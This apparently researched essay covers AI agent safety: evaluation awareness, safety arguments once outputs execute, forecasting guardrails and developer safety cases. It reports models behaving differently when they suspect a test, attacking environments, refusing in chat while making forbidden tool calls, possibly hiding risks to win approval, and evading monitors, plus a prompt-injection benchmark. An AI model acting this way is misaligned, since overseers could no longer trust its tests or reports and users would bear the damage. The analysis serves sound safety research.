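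The fall from 39% to 3.1% could mean that Anthropic's training worked, that the model recognizes tests better, or both. An informal experiment with its sister model, Claude Fable 5.2, shows that recognition can matter. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports giving the model a task that invites cheating, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced cheating from 34% to 7%. In the previous model, Fable 5.1, it made almost no difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers only one environment, and the model may have taken the line as a hint to behave well without concluding anything about whether the task was real.

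### What a simulated test can still show

Let s be the share of test runs in which a model thinks that someone is testing it, a its rate of misconduct in those runs, and b its rate in the others. The test measures

m = s × a + (1 − s) × b

The rate of misconduct in runs where the model doesn't suspect a test matters most for deployment, where it should have less reason to suspect one. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of runs and misbehaves in 3% of all runs. These figures are like those for Mythos 5.2, although its figures come from different tests. The rate of misconduct in the remaining 4% of runs could be anywhere from zero, if all the misconduct occurred when the model suspected a test, to 75%, if none did. If these rates held in deployment and the model suspected a test in 10% of sessions, it could misbehave in anywhere from 0.3% to 68% of all sessions. More runs of the same test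 would measure the overall 3% rate more precisely but wouldn't narrow that range much.

Researchers could study b directly using only the runs in which the model expresses no suspicion, but these are a small and unusual sample, and a model may suspect a test without saying so. In a 2026 follow-up to its blackmail study, Anthropic selected its main cases from transcripts in which the model did not mention an evaluation, and cautioned that this falls far short of ruling out subtler forms of awareness.

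Reading the hidden states helps somewhat. For the Mythos 5.2 system card, an investigator with interpretability tools looked for signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether this made the choices better or worse. A model that suspected a test but behaved the same anyway would cause no difficulty.

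When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a full simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A model that attacks only targets it correctly identifies as simulated is not dangerous, but Mythos 5 gave the same justification when the environment was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model has said that nothing is real. They left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

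A cleaner test would change the model's belief without putting anything suspicious in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could do this for other tendencies that awareness of testing obscures. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on documents in which a certain kind of server is always live, and another on documents in which it is always a sealed replica, then give both copies the same task on such a server. If only the second copy attacked, the belief that the server was live would explain why the first did not. If both attacked equally often, and each described the server as its documents had when asked, the belief would have made no difference to whether they attacked.

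## Which safety arguments about text prediction survive execution

Executing a model's output makes only one of the five arguments false, the human-in-between argument, which fails as soon as software runs a command that nobody has read. The short-horizon and no-stake arguments are about training and fail only when developers train the model on outcomes. The character argument may remain true, but an action does the same damage no matter whose goal it serves. The transcript argument is doubtful even before anything runs, because merely offering a model tools in its context can change its behavior.

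| Argument | Execution alone | Returned results | Outcome training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-between | Makes the premise false | Allow many actions per human decision | Can reward getting approval | Fails at once, but a harness can restore it |
| Short-horizon | No change | No change while the weights stay fixed | Makes the premise false | Survives execution, not outcome training |
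| No-stake | No change | No change while the weights stay fixed | Makes the premise false | Survives execution, not outcome training |
| Character | Leaves it true but makes it irrelevant to safety | Keep the character in place | Can put the character's goal into the weights | No protection once outputs run |
| Transcript | No change, but offering tools does change behavior | Can outweigh what the model says it believes | Can reward different conduct in different settings | Weak evidence |

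### Putting a person back in between

If a language model writes `rm -rf old_site/` in a tutorial, the command runs only if a reader decides to run it, whereas an agent's harness runs the command itself. The harness also adds the output to the model's context, so one request can lead to fifty commands, each written in response to the previous one's output, and the user may have read none of them.

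The best defense is that a harness can require a person to approve each command. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, partly supports this. Anthropic would consider serious harm from a model's unauthorized actions very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. But the company uses the model widely for research, training and security, sometimes without frequent human interaction. Approving every command also reduces the time that agents save, which is largely why they are useful.

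Approval also protects less than it seems to, since the command looks the same to the reviewer whether or not a backup exists. If reviewers catch 90% of the commands that would destroy the only copy of some data, and a company's agents propose 50 such commands in a year, five will still run. Outcome training could make this worse. If an agent is rewarded only when someone approves its commands, training favors whatever wins approval, which might include not mentioning that there is no backup.

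### Two arguments that hold until outcome training

When bash runs a command, nothing computes a loss or updates the weights. A pre-trained model in a live shell therefore satisfies the premises of the short-horizon and no-stake arguments as well as it did when its outputs were only text.

A model can still do harm even if it has no stake in the results of its output and training never rewarded it for steering toward particular results. Suppose it has learned from logs in which administrators delete the old directory 70% of the time and archive it otherwise. If someone connects it to 1,000 servers where `old_site/` is the only copy, it will delete about 700 of the directories. If it had instead written tutorials for the servers' administrators with the same probabilities, and 19 in 20 readers had noticed that they had no backup before deleting anything, only about 35 directories would have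 been lost.

Indifference rules out the danger that a model will try to bypass a filter because it wants a directory deleted. The model may still try to bypass the filter by imitating an administrator who would. It also has no reason of its own to check for a backup before deleting the directory.

Outcome training makes both premises false because it reinforces early choices based on their later results. In the o3 experiments, whether the late version kept its promise came to depend largely on what it predicted the grader would reward.

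Outcome training rewards steering only within a training task, as a defender of the short-horizon argument could point out. If the tasks last two hours, no reward depends on what happens next month. But the model may learn habits that extend further. Anthropic lists training that rewards long-horizon planning among the possible sources of misalignment. Such training could in theory lead a model to seek power in deployment, even if every outcome it was rewarded for was harmless.

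A similar fallback for the no-stake argument is that the model's stakes are narrow. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for training environments that encouraged goals reaching far beyond the task, or in which gaining resources or influence would help the model earn reward. It found none that scored highly on these criteria. This fallback replaces the premise that training never scores consequences with the weaker premise that training does not reward the pursuit of power. A separate check for faulty rewards missed some problems before training, and Anthropic has not measured how well that check works. Scientist AI keeps the original premise by excluding all training on outcomes.

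### Characters and transcripts

The remedy in the character argument was to replace the character by changing the context. This is harder when the results of the model's actions enter the context, because much of the context then consists of what the character has already done. Mythos 5 continued its simulated attack despite evidence that the target was a real person, though an explicit instruction not to attack usually stopped it.

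Outcome training can make changing the prompt an even less reliable remedy. The fine-tuned tic-tac-toe model, for example, no longer needed a prompt that asked for a win. We could still call a model that always pursues its score a character, but users could no longer rely on a new prompt to get a different character.

The character account is more useful as a guide to training. If a model's conduct depends on its character, developers can try to give it a good one. Training on careful advice to users greatly improved Claude Sonnet 4's conduct as an agent, although a similar attempt with gpt-oss-20b failed. This defense loses the reassurance of the original argument, because developers now have to care about the character's goals, which affect what the agent does.

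The transcript argument does not hold in general. Several models made unsafe tool calls for requests they had refused in chat, and some refused in words while making the forbidden call. A refusal in conversation is still some evidence of caution, and safety training that contained no tool calls has reduced harmful calls in several models.

A defender could rely on records of what the model does as an agent in tests instead of on conversations. Those records are better evidence, but the argument then requires the model to act the same way when it does not suspect a test. cheema calls this property evaluation invariance and points out that Claude's constitution includes it as a requirement. Under the constitution, the model should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and act as if the consequences may be real. Whether a given model does so has to be measured.

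### Forecasting another system's actions

A predictor with no stake in outcomes may be more useful as a check on another system than as an agent. A harness could query it about the effects of a proposed command, and it would have no goal that hiding the danger would serve. The guardrail in Scientist AI works this way, and the bound on dangerous predictors is meant to show that its forecasts are unlikely to be dishonest in a dangerous way. Honest forecasts make an agent safer only if they are also accurate and change what the agent does.

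Researchers have tested such guardrails with ordinary language models as forecasters. The no-stake argument does not cover these models because they have been through post-training, but the tests show what forecasting can add. *DreamGuard* (2026) explains the interest in these guardrails by noting that earlier ones moderated content, whereas once an agent's outputs become actions, a guardrail has to judge whether those actions are safe.

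*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports very favorable results with a computer-use agent running on GPT-4o. Before each action, a second model receives the state of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the current plan, a set of safety rules and up to seven recent steps. This model predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, and lists any rules that either would break. A fixed formula converts the violations into a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the harness blocks the action and gives the agent advice on revising the action and the plan.

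On the benchmark OS-Harm, the share of tasks in which the agent kept to the rules rose from 87% to 99%, and the share it completed rose from 22% to 35%. On WASP, where web pages contain planted instructions meant to hijack the agent, the first share rose from 54.8% to 97.6% and the second from 63.1% to 97.6%. The gains were smaller with a guardrail that judged actions without forecasting their effects. The agent then kept to the rules in about 93% of tasks on each benchmark, and completed 24% of tasks on OS-Harm and 76.2% on WASP.

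Forecasting should help most with delayed harm, but there is little evidence that it does. On the 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the unprotected agent broke the rules in only three (93.2% compliance), and *SafePred* reduced violations to zero. A general safety instruction in the prompt did the same, but the agent then completed only one task.

Chen and colleagues also had several guardrails label recorded steps from WASP as safe or unsafe. *SafePred* was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 89.4% and 89.5% for two guardrails without forecasts. Much of its advantage in the main experiment may therefore come from the advice it gives after blocking an action, rather than from detecting unsafe steps more accurately.

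### What happened when agents had forecasts

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tried to separate these effects. Four models acted as agents in digital workflows with rules about tools and private information, and in simulated household tasks. They worked under three conditions:

- **No forecasts:** the agent chose its actions as usual.
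- **Optional forecasts:** the agent could ask a forecaster about a proposed action, then do as it liked.
- **Gate:** the harness submitted proposed actions to the forecaster and blocked those it rated too risky, and the agent had to propose another.

The same model normally served as both agent and forecaster. The table's rule and completion scores run from 0 to 100 and apply to the digital workflows. The last column gives the share of household tasks that the agent verifiably completed safely.

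| Agent | Rule score: none / optional / gate | Completion score: none / gate | Safe household tasks: none / gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 82.4 | 23.0% / 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 | 20.4% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 77.3 | 28.3% / 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 85.2 | 27.5% / 26.0% |

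In the digital workflows, the gate raised every agent's rule score by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but in the household tasks it helped only Gemini. The smallest differences mean little, because Qwen's rule score without forecasts ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 across three separate comparisons. The gate also used about 6.3 times as many tokens in the workflows and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks. *DreamGuard* likewise describes the overhead of having a language model look ahead before each action as a drawback.

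Optional forecasts did little to improve safety. In the workflows, agents requested a forecast in 25% to 47% of tasks and changed their next action after about 90% of those requests, but at most 20% of the recorded changes corrected an unsafe action. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra never requested a forecast. Earlier agents had also made little use of exact copies of their environments, so this weakness has persisted beyond at least one generation of models.

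Qwen's rule score rose by 8.3 points when it did its own forecasting, but by only 2.7 points when Gemini was the forecaster and 3.7 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash was. These results don't support the explanation that some of the failures happened because the agent and the forecaster were usually the same model and so missed the same problems.

### Where the forecasts were wrong

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven forecasters on recorded sessions, up to six actions ahead in the workflows and three in the household tasks. Many forecasters had high overall accuracy but missed many of the risky actions. This can happen when risky actions are rare. If 50 of 1,000 actions are risky and a forecaster flags only ten of them, with no false alarms, it is right 96% of the time but misses 80% of the risky actions.

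Several models identified a much smaller share of the risks beyond the first action. The test was demanding because the forecaster had to assess a specific later action in the recording without seeing the agent's actions in between. It could correctly predict the effect of deleting a directory and still fail to predict that the agent would publish a customer's data three steps later. The simulator from *Qwen-AgentWorld* identified a comparatively stable share when asked directly about later risks.

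A false reassurance can be worse than no forecast. In one workflow, an agent had drafted a compliance report and consulted the forecaster before filing it because filing was irreversible. The forecaster found no violations, and the agent treated this as confirmation and filed the report. The benchmark then recorded a breach of a rule about access to other cases.

### Where good forecasts did not help

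Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents use the content of a forecast by altering the gate's messages to them. When they replaced the explanation with unrelated text, Qwen's rule score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that safety can improve even when the forecast is corrupted. But they left the forecaster's classification of the action as risky or not intact, so the gate could still block the right actions. The result shows that Qwen could break fewer rules without the real explanation but needed it to finish its work. With Gemini, unrelated text lowered both scores.

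In another version, they reversed the judgment, so the gate tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones. Qwen's rule score was 90.1, higher than with correct forecasts, but its completion score was 13.7. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for following the rules and 4.7 for completion. An agent that can hardly do anything breaks few rules, so a guardrail's safety score means little without the completion score.

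The researchers also replaced the forecasts with actual results, obtained by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. This raised Gemini's rule score from 72.2 with ordinary forecasts to 82.4, but Qwen and GLM did no better than with forecasts. Even perfect knowledge of an action's immediate result does not prevent a violation several actions later, and it may not reveal all the harm done by the action itself. Running `rm -rf old_site/` on a copy of the server would show that the command removed the directory, as the user asked, but not that the directory had no backup, unless someone had included a check for one.

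In one household task, a correct warning stopped a dangerous action only the first time. An agent was about to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulated strip could not be switched off. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecaster identified the same hazard but rated the risk at 0.45, below the 0.7 threshold, partly because pouring was the task. The harness let the agent pour, and the safety check failed.

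These tests support a gate more than advice, because a gate doesn't depend on the agent using the forecast. But the forecaster still has to identify the harm, and the threshold has to stay in place when the safe alternative fails.

### What safety cases for agents assume instead

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The safety cases that leading developers published in 2025 and 2026 assume that a model can act. They address whether it would attempt serious harm, whether it could succeed and whether anyone would stop it.

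Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4 relied on the premises that the model had no coherent dangerous goals and that it was too unreliable to carry out complex sabotage undetected. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that the model lacked the ability to cause harm, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls an inability argument. According to DeepMind, a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and enough awareness of its situation. Tests suggested that Gemini did not have both.

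*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) uses two accidents to dispute the first premise. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both accidents involved access to an important system and a failure of the ordinary checks, but no stealth.

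The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind's "AI model" meant the network alone or included its harness, tools and memory. This is a serious gap for an agent, since a new tool can make new kinds of harm possible without any change to the network. The safety case may also stop holding, because it relies on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are working to improve some of them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) likewise argues that safety cases should track a system's capabilities throughout its life.

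By 2026, Anthropic no longer thought that limited permissions could rule out any of the kinds of sabotage it considered, because Mythos Preview had the opportunity to perform most of the actions involved. Its safety case rests on evidence that the model is unlikely to attempt them and that monitoring and security would probably stop it if it did. Each of the older arguments about text has a rough counterpart here. Monitoring, sandboxes and blocking software replace the person between the model's text and its effects. Screening of training environments replaces the claim that training never scores consequences, and tests of the model as an agent replace evidence from conversation. The new premises are less general, because each concerns a particular model and set of safeguards. Anthropic points out, for example, that UK AISI's tests of Mythos 5 deliberately enabled internet access and ran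 without the usual safeguards against hacking. A safety case that depended on those safeguards would not have covered these tests.

The first of eight claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade oversight deliberately. Many of the other claims depend on this one. A model that could hide its goals from tests could probably also hide its actions from monitors. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has dangerous goals, and monitoring misses 5% of harmful attempts by ordinary models. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 0.05%. But if a model that had concealed such goals could evade monitoring half the time, the risk would be ten times higher, at 0.5%.

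Discovering a harmful action late can help improve the next model, but it can't restore a deleted directory that had no backup. Anthropic's record gives reason to doubt that its monitoring works quickly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real companies' systems during tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them, but Anthropic did not discover the fourth, from January, until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them and found no other case as serious. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi objects that the company noticed the first incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

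Outside checks of these arguments have been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

A developer's safety case may depend on oversight that exists only inside the developer, which creates a further difficulty for companies that buy access to its model. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine a robotics company that uses a coding agent to write software for robots working alongside people. They start from DeepMind's safety case, remove its premise about oversight, and have to build a new argument for how the company would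 check the code. One problem they identify is that switching off the agent would not remove its code from products the company has already shipped. They add that developers do not currently offer safety cases for their models that customers could build on.

Even a sound case of this kind would not cover many of the harms that agents have already caused. Anthropic explicitly excludes honest mistakes from the threat it assesses. By OpenAI's account, GPT-5.6 made this kind of mistake when it deleted home directories. The deletions required only a shell with full access to the files, not a dangerous goal or covert ability.
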